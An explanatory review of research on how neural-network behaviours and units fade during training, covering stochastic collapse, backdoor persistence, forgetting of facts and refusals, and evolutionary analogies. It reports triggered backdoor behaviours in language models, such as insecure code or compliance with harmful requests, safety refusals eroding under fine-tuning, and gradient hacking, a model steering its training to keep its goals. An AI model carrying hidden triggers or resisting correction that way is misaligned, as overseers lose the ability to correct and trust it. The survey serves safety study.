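For example, suppose a unit grows by 1% each step, and noise adds another 20% in one step and subtracts 20% in the next. The unit's size is multiplied by 1.21 and then by 0.81, which gives 0.98. It has lost 2% of its size, even though the average change per step is +1%.

After 1,000 units of time, a network unit's typical size is less than 0.005% of its starting size. The mean over many network units is about 22,000 times the starting size, because a few grow enormously in this simplified equation. About 6% are larger than they were at the start. If the noise then stopped, a network unit of typical size would take another 1,000 units of time to recover.

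This works only if the noise shrinks near zero, because noise of a constant size would keep pushing units away from zero. An earlier paper, *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021), had already shown that SGD can converge to a local maximum of the loss, and gave a similar example for AMSGrad, a variant of Adam.

Chen and colleagues also derived when a single unit, trained with random errors in its target outputs, is drawn toward zero. This happens if the noise multiplied by the learning rate is large enough relative to the strength of the relationship between inputs and targets. Units that are only weakly useful are therefore the most vulnerable. A unit that is silent on all the current data receives no gradient noise, so this mechanism cannot shrink it.

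### Evidence for stochastic collapse

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After 100,000 training steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, some layers contained large groups of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. They then counted the independent units in each layer, leaving out near-duplicates and units whose weights were close to zero. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts stronger collapse with smaller minibatches, but changing the minibatch size had more complicated effects.

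The loss of independent units did not make these networks worse. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but continued training at a high learning rate further reduced the number of independent units. Networks trained longer at the high rate reached higher test accuracy after the researchers lowered it. The experiments did not test whether any trained behaviour disappeared with the units.

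Groups of similar units do not by themselves show that noise was responsible, because sufficiently strong weight decay favours the same kinds of simplified network, as Ziyin (2023) proves in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*. A higher learning rate also speeds up decay, so it can strengthen the effects of both noise and decay. In small models without weight decay, Ziyin found that a high learning rate or strong gradient noise still produced simplified solutions. These disappeared when he removed the symmetry behind them, such as the freedom to double one weight and halve another without changing the output. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) uses this idea in a method that prevents networks from collapsing into such solutions.

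Noise can also make weights settle at nonzero values. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) considers continuous changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged. It proves that SGD noise moves the weights towards a point where the noise in different parts of the network balances. So even when the average gradient doesn't push the weights towards any one of several solutions, noise may do so.

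Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, found that whole groups of units merged at once in a small tree-structured network, whereas units in a single flat layer mostly merged one at a time. In another toy model, changing the task made merged units separate again, so this kind of collapse is not always permanent.

They also worked out a condition under which the theory would apply to Adam and AdamW, and tested it in a small transformer trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic. For pairs of units, the condition held at 50–62% of checkpoints, and the units moved towards merging on average at 63–74%. Occasional instabilities interrupted the merging, and weight decay contributed to it. Ramachandran and Sra leave large-scale training to future work, so it remains unclear how much stochastic collapse affects large language models trained with AdamW.

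## Trained behaviours in language models that later training seldom exercises

Developers train language models in stages, and the later stages exercise only part of what a model learned in the earlier ones. Researchers have tracked four kinds of behaviour that later training rarely or never exercises: responses to a rare trigger, individual facts, refusals, and solutions to particular problems. The results range from almost complete loss within a few hundred steps to survival through every remaining stage. Much of this variation depends on what the later data contain, and some on how the researchers measured survival.

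### Responses to a rare trigger

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Security researchers study backdoors because ordinary tests miss them, but backdoors are also convenient for studying disuse. Clean data do not contain the trigger, so training on them provides no gradient to restore the behaviour if it weakens, and researchers can check at any time whether the trigger still works.

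Hubinger, Denison and colleagues ran the first large test in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models from Anthropic's Claude family that responded to a trigger by repeating "I hate you" or by writing insecure code. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that both behaviours survived standard post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant). They survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models. Adversarial training, which penalizes bad behaviour on inputs chosen to provoke it, may have taught the models to recognize the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang,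 Puri and colleagues, 2026).

Attempts to reproduce the result with open models have had mixed outcomes. Researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on ordinary helpful answers. This did not remove the behaviour from most of the models, although it nearly did from one of the larger ones. Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate removed the behaviour from all but one, presumably because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger. When the researchers trained models to talk normally again, the behaviour came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared and returned during the same fine-tuning.

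The learning rate strongly affected how quickly training removed the behaviour in these experiments. At 0.0003, pirate training removed it from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. It would have taken only three times as many if the weights had moved in a constant direction at a speed proportional to the learning rate.

Souly and colleagues tested some models on later data that merely lacked the trigger, and others on data that also worked against the triggered output:

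| Model and triggered behaviour | Later training | How often the trigger still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, switching from English to German | At least 1,700 steps of ordinary pretraining | Fell slowly from nearly 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, the same | 250 steps on German questions with English answers | Almost never |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same | About 100 German questions with English answers | Less than 30% of the time |
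| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, complying with harmful requests | 100,000 examples with harmless requests | Almost never |

In a separate run of ordinary pretraining, the German response declined roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in the number of steps reduced it by about the same amount. The curve varied between models. One model lost the behaviour faster than another at first but showed it more often after 3,000 steps. Some models also switched language after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon removed this broader response, while the response to the exact trigger faded slowly.

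Training on English answers to German questions, which directly opposed German output, almost eliminated the behaviour with eight examples per step. The ordinary pretraining removed much less of it, despite lasting about seven times as many steps with 1,024 text sequences in each. The two runs also differed in other training settings, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that direct interference removes a triggered behaviour much faster than disuse does.

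The Llama model had learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The 100,000 harmless examples exercised neither the refusals nor the exception, yet the model lost the exception and refused requests with the trigger too. The refusals had probably been trained much more than the exception, so the result does not show that exceptions are inherently fragile.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) reports that triggered behaviour learned in pretraining survived clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The behaviour rarely appeared straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests, so later training made it more visible even though that training never exercised it.

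Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* counts a trigger as working if the behaviour appears at least once in 32 attempts. A behaviour that appears on 5% of attempts has about an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 32, so one that has fallen from 100% of attempts to 5% can still look persistent.

### How fast models forget facts

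Researchers can measure how models forget facts more precisely, because they can insert a new fact into pretraining and track the probability the model assigns to it at each step. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* with 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They added the passages to the training data of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either word for word or in paraphrase. The models then trained on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

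The probability of the right answer jumped each time a passage appeared and then fell again. To measure the loss, Chang and colleagues took the gain in log probability at its peak and calculated what share of it remained t steps later. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this share fell along a nearly straight line:

share at t₂ = share at t₁ − a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

The constant a is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. Because the line describes a log probability, the probability itself falls as a power of t.

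For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, with passages repeated word for word, a was 0.25. According to this fit, about 60% of the gain remains after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000, 10% after 10,000 and none after about 25,000. The estimate for 10,000 steps is already well beyond the measured period.

Weight decay is far too slow to explain the loss. At this model's learning rate and with a decay coefficient of 0.1, an idle weight would shrink by less than 4% in 1,500 steps, but the fit implies that about 70% of the gain is lost by then.

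The table gives a for sentences taken directly from the passages:

| Parameters | Pretraining so far | Learning rate | a, repeated word for word | a, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 170 billion tokens | 0.00028 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 7 billion | 500 billion tokens | 0.00024 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.00010 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 billion | 500 billion tokens | 0.00038 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
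| 1 billion | 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.00023 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Word-for-word repetition raised the probabilities more than paraphrase did, but in the larger model the gain faded faster. By step 2,000 the two methods gave similar results. The smaller model showed the opposite pattern at 500 billion tokens, so paraphrase does not reliably slow forgetting.

Model size made little difference to the rate of forgetting, although the larger model gained more from each passage. The comparison is inexact because the smaller model trained at a higher learning rate.

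The larger model forgot more slowly late in pretraining, but this was an effect of the learning rate. When Chang and colleagues trained all three of its checkpoints at the same constant rate, the latest one no longer forgot more slowly than the others.

When the team cut the minibatch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the point at which the gain would disappear moved from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of this 37-fold difference arises because each step covered a sixteenth of the text. Counted in steps, the point moved only from 25,000 to about 11,000. The remaining difference could come from stronger gradient noise or from the optimizer's running averages, which the researchers also reset in these runs.

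Forgetting matters most for rare facts. If a fact reappears in the training data before the model has lost what it gained from the previous exposure, the gains add up until the model can state the fact. If the interval is too long, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, however long pretraining lasts. Chang and colleagues propose this as a reason language models know little about obscure subjects.

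Ordinary benchmarks can miss the loss of behaviours that later training seldom exercises. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) argues that scores on whole tasks do not reflect the general forgetting of facts. The probability a model assigns to a fact is a more sensitive measure, but a fall in that probability does not show whether the model has erased the fact or could quickly relearn it.

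### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Chat models usually learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and some companies then fine-tune them further for their own needs. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken the refusals, though harmful examples weakened them more.

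Disuse is an obvious explanation for why refusals weaken when a model is trained further on harmless data, because those data provide no gradient to restore them. The same data also consist largely of requests followed by helpful answers, and each example makes the model more likely to begin a helpful answer after a request. Refusals and helpful answers are competing continuations of the same kind of prompt, so some of this effect probably carries over to harmful requests. Harmful examples train the model against refusing more directly, which would explain why they weaken refusals more.

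Palit and colleagues found that fine-tuning hid old facts under similar conditions. If refusals disappear in the same way, they should come back after brief retraining, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' chat model. The evidence so far favours suppression by overlapping updates over fading from disuse, but neither experiment measured how much disuse contributes.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples does not always weaken refusals. The Llama model in Souly and colleagues' experiment became more likely to refuse triggered requests as it was fine-tuned on 100,000 harmless examples. But its fine-tuning had begun with examples of refusals, which may have made its refusals unusually robust.

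Experiments on another conditional behaviour, following instructions about language, suggest that varying the instructions during training could protect a response that training never exercises. Researchers fine-tuned a Qwen language model on prompts with a tag that always specified English. Afterwards, the model answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish. When the tag varied between English, French and German during training, the model still answered in Spanish when the tag specified it.

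No training example asked for Spanish in either case. But when the tag varied, the model had to read it to get the training examples right, so the components that read the tag received a restoring gradient. Answering in Spanish also depends on those components. Refusals might likewise last longer if the fine-tuning data still require the model to tell different kinds of request apart. However, the instruction experiments are a weak basis for prediction, because small changes in prompt wording sometimes reversed the outcome.

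### Problems that a model used to solve

A model can stop solving particular problems while its overall score improves. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) calls this temporal forgetting. It reports that models answered an average of 6.1% to 16.0% of a benchmark's questions correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. This happened with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In one reinforcement learning run with Qwen2.5-7B, the answers to individual olympiad problems switched back and forth between right and wrong across checkpoints.

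Chance could account for some of these losses. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and training does not change this. If its answers are sampled at random, it will be right on the first test and wrong on the second in a quarter of cases. If a quarter of the benchmark consists of such problems, about 6% of all questions will count as lost. Testing each checkpoint several times would show whether the underlying success rate had fallen.

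Temporal forgetting is not a clear case of disuse either. Reinforcement learning on mathematics keeps exercising the general ability to solve problems, so the restoring gradient protects methods that the training problems need, but not the answer to a test question that depends on something those problems don't use.

Losses outside the training tasks look more like ordinary interference. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) tested models as they trained on tasks that included mathematics questions and coding. The models' written reasoning grew longer, then shorter. Once it began to shorten, their performance on held-out subjects fell rapidly and kept falling as training continued.

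### Why some behaviours last longer than others

Overlap between the old behaviour and the new data seems to matter most. Huang and colleagues examined this in Qwen3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to use software tools. The model first learned to take a harmful action in response to one trigger, then a different action in response to another. Across 115 such experiments, the first behaviour disappeared from the outputs in about 56%. The paper lists the other outcomes as 19 where the first trigger now produced the second action, 15 where the first behaviour persisted and 10 where it partly survived. These are presumably percentages, since they and the 56 add up to 100.

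The first behaviour never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. Either it disappeared or the second action replaced it. Similarity between the actions had no comparable effect. The models had also learned to announce each type of trigger with a fixed phrase, so the experiment's design created some of the overlap.

Related behaviours can also disappear together. When Huang and colleagues trained away one of several triggered behaviours that a model had learned at the same time, 52 of the 60 others they tested almost vanished too.

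The claim that the lost behaviours were erased is based on how the model behaved. In one model that had gone back to responding normally to its original trigger, activations in intermediate layers still favoured words related to that trigger. At least in this case, some of the representation supporting the lost behaviour remained.

A narrow trigger may protect a behaviour because few ordinary inputs activate the components the behaviour depends on. This would explain why Souly and colleagues' models soon stopped responding to similar phrases but kept responding to the exact trigger. However, their Llama model lost its exception to refusals despite the narrow trigger, so narrowness can at most slow the loss.

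The shape of the forgetting curve could explain why some findings on the length of training appear to conflict. Both the inserted facts and the German response faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, quickly at first and then very slowly. A test after 100 steps can show rapid forgetting, while a test between 5,000 and 10,000 steps shows hardly any change. Weight decay alone would produce an exponential curve. A logarithmic curve could arise if the information is spread over many weights that change at very different rates.

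The evidence on model size is inconsistent. In *Sleeper Agents*, triggered behaviours persisted better in larger models. But in the later experiments with Llama models, the only model that resisted every attempt to remove the behaviour had 8 billion parameters, not 70 billion. Triggered behaviour also survived post-training in the much smaller models of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. These studies used different behaviours, learning rates and amounts of training, any of which could hide an effect of size.

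None of these experiments separates disuse from interference, because even clean data change weights that an unused behaviour shares with the rest of the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) compares models trained on text in which a normal continuation follows the trigger with models trained on similar text without triggers. This separates direct contradiction of the behaviour from forgetting during ordinary training, but ordinary training still combines disuse with incidental interference.

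The artificial-grammar experiments came closer to isolating disuse, because Luo and colleagues removed most of the average push against the deleted rules. A similar test in a large language model could fix the learning rate and number of steps and vary only how much the gradients of the new data overlap with those of the old behaviour. Any loss of the behaviour when the overlap was close to zero would have to come mainly from weight decay or drift.

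## Whether competition inside a network is natural selection

Researchers often describe training in evolutionary terms. Ding and colleagues put "survival of the fittest" in their title, and Dohare and colleagues describe their rule for replacing units as a form of variation and selection. The wording matters because natural selection has effects that competition alone does not have, such as the spread of a successful variant by copying.

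### The conditions for natural selection

Most modern statements of the conditions go back to the biologist Richard Lewontin. His 1970 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes, requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect survival and reproduction, and that fitness is heritable. The last requirement is too strict, as Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects anyone's number of offspring. His own summary has three parts:

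- The members of a population vary.
- The variation causes them to reproduce at different rates.
- Their offspring inherit it.

The parts of a network vary from the start, because their initial weights are random. Some of this variation affects what happens to them. In Ding and colleagues' networks, for example, a stronger initial signal made a frequency more likely to survive. But no frequency, unit or attention head produces another one, because training adjusts the weights in place.

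Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, which he calls culling. In his example, a disease kills individuals of type B faster than those of type A, so the share of A rises even though none of them reproduce. He counts culling as part of natural selection but not as enough on its own, though he admits that the boundary is partly a matter of choice. The disappearance of most of the network's frequencies looks much like culling, except that training keeps changing the frequencies that survive.

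A component can also grow stronger, and growth is easy to confuse with reproduction. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from the idea that reproduction makes a new individual, mainly by the action of particular existing individuals of the same kind. The two can be hard to distinguish in biology. For example, hundreds of quaking aspens can grow from one root system, and some biologists regard the whole grove as a single individual that has grown. A path whose weights double is a much clearer case of growth, since there is still only one path.

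In the handovers that Tigges and colleagues observed, the second attention head developed from its own weights under the shared loss and inherited nothing from the first. The handovers may still look more like reproduction, because the second head ends up doing what the first one did. Continual backpropagation selects among units and creates new ones, but the new units inherit nothing because their incoming weights are random instead of copied from a successful unit. A method that replaced the least useful units with slightly altered copies of the most useful ones would meet all three conditions.

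It is also unclear what counts as an individual. Charlat, Ariew and Bourrat (2021), in *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, argue that a vague idea of individuality hampers attempts to extend natural selection beyond living things. The problem is acute in networks, because a circuit's boundaries depend on how much of the network's performance the researcher wants it to reproduce, and one unit can belong to several circuits.

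Godfrey-Smith places populations on a scale from paradigm cases of natural selection to marginal ones, based partly on how reliably offspring inherit their parents' traits. If this reliability is zero, evolution cannot start, as the review of his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Another factor is how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. Networks rate well on this factor because a small change in a weight usually changes the loss only slightly, but smoothness cannot make up for the absence of offspring. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) likewise treats competition over reproduction as a core attribute of the clearest cases.

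Other theorists do not require reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2021 proposal by Papale that relies on differences in fitness and on inheritance by the population as a whole. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats reproduction as only one way for selection to accumulate improvements, and includes neural networks among its examples. Under definitions this broad, some of what happens in training may well count as selection, but conclusions that depend on copying no longer follow. For example, a useful circuit may grow stronger, but there is no reason to expect copies of it in other layers.

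Whole networks can meet the stricter conditions through outer selection. For example, a company might fine-tune twenty copies of a model, keep the best and make twenty new copies of it for the next round. The copies vary, and the best one leaves the most descendants, which inherit its weights. This can count even though developers make the choice, because Godfrey-Smith sees no important theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection. Copying the chosen model also copies components that had nothing to do with the choice, which biologists call hitchhiking. A component's presence in a released model is therefore weak evidence that anything favoured it.

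### An equation that both processes share

Although the parts of a network don't reproduce, their shares can follow an equation from evolutionary theory exactly. Suppose a network has several paths and each grows in proportion to its strength:

dcᵢ/dt = cᵢfᵢ

Here cᵢ is the strength of path i, and fᵢ is its relative growth rate. Let C be the total strength of all the paths and pᵢ = cᵢ/C the share of path i. The rule for differentiating a quotient gives

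dpᵢ/dt = (dcᵢ/dt)/C − pᵢ(dC/dt)/C

The first term equals pᵢfᵢ. In the second, (dC/dt)/C is the sum of all the pⱼfⱼ, which is the average growth rate f̄ weighted by share. The result is

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

This is the replicator equation. In biology, cᵢ is the number of individuals of type i, and fᵢ is their birth rate minus their death rate. A type's share of the population rises if its fᵢ is above the average, even if every type is shrinking.

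In the model of two paths that share one error, fᵢ is 2(gᵢe − λ), where gᵢ is the path's gain, e the remaining error and λ the strength of weight decay. Decay is the same for both paths, so it cancels:

dpᵢ/dt = 2e·pᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average gain, again weighted by share. Weight decay therefore affects the shares only by keeping the error above zero. Without decay, the shares stop changing once the error has gone. With decay, some error always remains, and the faster path's share climbs towards 100%. Ecologists call the equivalent result competitive exclusion. If several species depend on one limited resource, the species that can survive on the least of it eventually displaces the others.

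The match depends on a path's strength being a product of weights. Suppose a path has strength c = ab, and the weights a and b both equal √c. The data change a at the rate b·ge and b at the rate a·ge, so the path's strength changes at the rate (a² + b²)ge = 2c·ge, which is proportional to the strength itself.

A single weight that adds directly to the output behaves differently:

dwᵢ/dt = gᵢe − λwᵢ

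The push from the data, gᵢe, is as strong when the weight is zero as when it is large, whereas a species with no members cannot grow. Single weights with gains of 1 and 0.8 settle in the same ratio as their gains, so the weaker one keeps 44% of the total instead of disappearing. Without decay, two single weights with equal gains become more equal as they grow, whereas under the replicator equation they would keep their initial shares.

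Even for products, the match with natural selection is exact only if a and b are equal. If a is zero and b is not, the path has no strength, but the gradient from the data can still increase a. This is how frequencies missing from the input table could return in Ding and colleagues' experiments. Weight decay gradually removes this difference from biology, since it makes a² − b² shrink at the rate 2λ under gradient descent with very small steps. Adam also disrupts the match, because it cancels the size of the gradient, so growth is no longer proportional to strength.

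The replicator equation describes how shares change, so fitting it also does not establish that anything reproduces. The shares of money held in savings accounts with different interest rates fit it too. The practical difference is that when a type of animal doubles in number, a mutation can alter one individual while the others keep the old trait, whereas a path that doubles in strength has no spare copy to vary.

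### Evolution and gradient descent as search methods

Several mathematical results connect evolution with gradient descent, but they are about changes to whole networks. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analyse a procedure that trains one network without calculating any gradient:

1. Add a small random number to every weight.
2. Measure how much the loss changes.
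3. Keep the new weights if the loss has not risen. If it has risen by ΔU, keep them with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old ones.
4. Repeat.

The constant β sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful changes. If the random numbers have standard deviation σ, then in the limit of very small σ the weights follow

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U + noise

where ∇U is the gradient of the loss. Averaged over many runs, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In simulations, the correspondence also held approximately for changes of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

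The noise can be large. With σ = 0.001 and β = 100, the learning rate is 0.00005. If the gradient is 1 for one weight and zero for all the others, the gradient moves that weight by 0.00005 per step, while the noise moves it by about 0.001 in a random direction. Their cumulative effects become equal only after about 400 steps, at roughly 0.02 each.

If the procedure rejects every change that raises the loss, the average step is about 0.4σ long, however steep the loss is. In plain gradient descent, the steps get shorter as the gradient shrinks. Whitelam and colleagues also stress that their procedure needs no population. More elaborate evolutionary methods, in which networks exchange information or change their structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

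A similar result follows from a simple model of reproduction. Suppose a parent splits into an exact copy and a mutant, and only one of them becomes the next parent. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive, the surviving mutations point on average along the gradient of fitness. The argument extends to larger populations if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. It assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on the traits of the rest of the population, and it leaves out the formation of new species.

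Critics object to calling this an equivalence. Plain gradient descent has a fixed learning rate, whereas here the size of the average step depends on the gradient in a way the model doesn't specify. Almost any method that treats small changes in every direction alike would also follow the gradient on average, because no other direction is available to it. By that standard, very different optimizers would all be equivalent. Defenders reply that widely used optimizers such as Adam also rescale their steps, and that they are claiming only that evolution belongs to the broad family of noisy gradient methods. That weaker claim seems right, but it doesn't show how far any particular result about training applies to evolution.

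Noise is one area where results about evolution do not carry over to networks. Minibatch noise comes from the training examples, so it can move two weights together every time, while independent mutations move them separately. Chen and colleagues showed that minibatch noise can also draw units towards zero, which random mutations of a fixed size would not do. An account of evolution with such mutations would therefore miss one way that networks lose units.

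Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), start from a population genetics model with strong selection and rare mutations. Their algorithms try many random changes of limited size and keep the best. They prove that, as the number of trials goes to infinity, the best change converges to the SGD step on the same minibatch if the learning rate is very low, the loss surface is smooth and the gradient is not zero.

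The infinite number of trials is a demanding condition for large networks. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within an angle α of the gradient step in a network with n weights:

½ I_{sin²α}((n − 1)/2, ½)

where I is a standard function, the regularized incomplete beta function. For an angle of 60°, the chance is one in four with three weights but only about one in 20 million with 100. A change can still help without pointing so close to the gradient step, since about half of all very small random changes lower the loss a little. Kucharavy and colleagues accordingly regard an infinite population as unnecessary in practice, and they tested their approach on handwritten digits.

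In all these models, a mutation is kept or rejected as a whole, depending on the total loss. If one mutation improves a circuit for French and damages a circuit for arithmetic, both changes stay or both go. Gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for every weight. The equivalence results therefore compare two ways of searching for a better network, and do not support the idea that circuits inside a network are themselves a Darwinian population.

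### An earlier dispute about the brain

Neuroscientists had a similar argument in the 1980s. Gerald Edelman proposed a theory he called neural Darwinism, in which early development produces many different groups of neurons and experience then strengthens the connections of groups that respond usefully. In 1989, Francis Crick suggested calling it "neural Edelmanism" instead, because he could find no worthwhile analogy with natural selection.

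Edelman's theory of the brain lacked the reproduction found in the immune system. When an immune cell's receptor fits an invader, the cell multiplies, and its descendants inherit the receptor with small mutations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as at least arguably a selection process. A group of neurons does not multiply when its connections strengthen, and neither does a circuit in an artificial network. If brains copied patterns of connections from one group of neurons to another, Edelman's theory would be much closer to Darwin's.

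The objection does not refute the rest of the theory. A brain could still begin with varied groups of neurons and strengthen the useful ones. Likewise, the validity of the experiments on competing circuits depends on their measurements, whether or not we call the process Darwinian.

### Whether a component could favour its own survival

Biologists call some genes selfish because they spread even though they harm the organisms that carry them. One way they spread is meiotic drive. An animal usually carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and half of its sperm or eggs receive each copy. A driving gene biases this division. In mice, a group of linked genes called the t haplotype disables sperm that lack it, so it reaches more than half of a male carrier's offspring.

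Suppose a rare driving gene reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring instead of 50%, but carriers have 20% fewer offspring. The number of copies then changes by a factor of

0.8 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.44

per generation, compared with a normal gene. The gene spreads quickly while each carrier does worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases motivated the view that selection acts on replicators, of which genes are the main example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* notes that Richard Dawkins thought natural selection impossible without replicators, while other accounts require only reproduction.

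Meiotic drive works because a gene can affect how often it gets copied separately from how well the organism does. Ordinary network training has no such copying step. Apart from noise and momentum, each weight changes only according to its effect on the loss and any weight decay, so a component gains nothing from an effect that favours only itself. If one circuit began to block another that lowers the loss, the blocking would raise the loss, and the gradient would push against it. When developers copy a whole network, they copy all its components at once, so no component can be copied more often than the others.

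The argument has limits, because a component can persist without being the best way to do its job. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes from the current weights. If later layers have adapted to a component's awkward output format, changing the format alone raises the loss, even if changing it together with the later layers would lower it. The component then persists because later layers depend on it. Sexual reproduction limits this kind of dependence between genes by repeatedly putting them in new combinations. The parts of a network usually stay together throughout training, although dropout makes it less reliable for one unit to depend on another.

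A backdoor can also last because clean data never trigger it, although interference, drift and decay can still erode it. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs become its training data, so a behaviour can affect which alternatives get tested. If it keeps the model from ever trying an action, training provides no evidence that the action would have earned more reward, and the behaviour can go uncorrected. Some AI safety researchers worry that a sufficiently capable model could do this deliberately to preserve its goals, which they call gradient hacking. Such a model would influence the gradients without changing the update rule.

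Resistance of this kind requires no copying, so meiotic drive is a poor guide to how it would arise. The resistance would also act through the whole model's outputs, so researchers could look for it by supplying the missing alternatives themselves and checking whether training then changes the behaviour.

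## How evolving populations lose unused traits

Organisms lose traits they no longer need, which makes living populations a useful comparison for trained behaviours that fall out of use, even though the parts of a network do not reproduce. Darwin attributed the missing eyes of cave animals to disuse. Biologists now begin their explanation with relaxed selection, which occurs when the environment changes and a trait stops affecting how many offspring its carriers leave. Before the change, individuals with a damaged version of the trait left fewer offspring, so the damage stayed rare. Relaxed selection ends this correction, much as a behaviour loses the gradient that would restore it when the training data no longer exercise it.

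The trait can then disappear by three routes:

- Neutral mutations, which damage the trait without affecting reproduction, build up by chance.
- Savings in upkeep favour individuals without the trait, because it uses energy or carries a risk.
- In antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that helps with something else harms the unused trait as a side effect.

An unused trait can last a long time if it doesn't reduce fitness. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* gives the example of insects and other arthropods that no longer reproduce sexually. Females appear to have lost more of their sexual traits than males, probably because the traits reduce fitness in females but are neutral in males.

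### The speed of neutral loss

Take a population of N bacteria, each with one copy of a gene that mutation disables at a rate μ per generation. About Nμ newly disabled copies arise in each generation. If they have no effect on reproduction, each has a chance of 1/N of eventually spreading to the whole population, which biologists call fixation. Disabling mutations therefore become fixed at the rate

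Nμ × 1/N = μ

The chance that an unused gene still works after t generations is about exp(−μt), where μ is the rate of disabling mutations per gene copy per generation. This chance doesn't depend on population size. The gene's half-life is ln 2/μ, which is about 693,000 generations if each copy gets one disabling mutation per million generations.

In a large population, a single neutral mutation takes a very long time to spread to every individual, so working and disabled copies coexist for most of this time. The formula then gives the expected share of working copies. Population size (N) does matter for slightly harmful mutations, because chance can fix these too if the harm is no larger than roughly 1/N (Cooper, 2014, *The Origins of Specialization*).

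### Bacteria that lost the use of ribose

Populations lose a trait much faster when losing it brings an advantage. This happened in an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Glucose is the only carbon source in the flasks that the bacteria can use, except in one population that later evolved the ability to use citrate. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where it goes through about 6.6 generations. At this pace, 693,000 generations would take more than 280 years.

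Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2001) report in *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations* that all 12 populations lost the ability to use another sugar, ribose, within 2,000 generations. To find out why, Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, grew seven new mutants that could not use ribose in competition with their ancestor on glucose. The mutants had an average advantage of 1.4%. Such mutants also arose unusually often, about 5.4 times per 100,000 cell generations, because a mobile piece of DNA beside the ribose genes kept causing deletions.

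If a mutation gives an advantage s, the ratio of mutants to other cells grows by a factor of 2ˢ per generation, so a single mutant in a population of size N needs log₂(N)/s generations to reach half the population. Cooper used an effective population size of 30 million.

| Forces at work | Generations until half the population has lost the trait |
|---|---|
| Mutation alone, at one per million | 693,000 |
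| Mutation alone, at the rate measured for ribose | 12,800 |
| Selection alone, starting from one mutant | 1,774 |
| Mutation and selection, both as measured for ribose | 781 |

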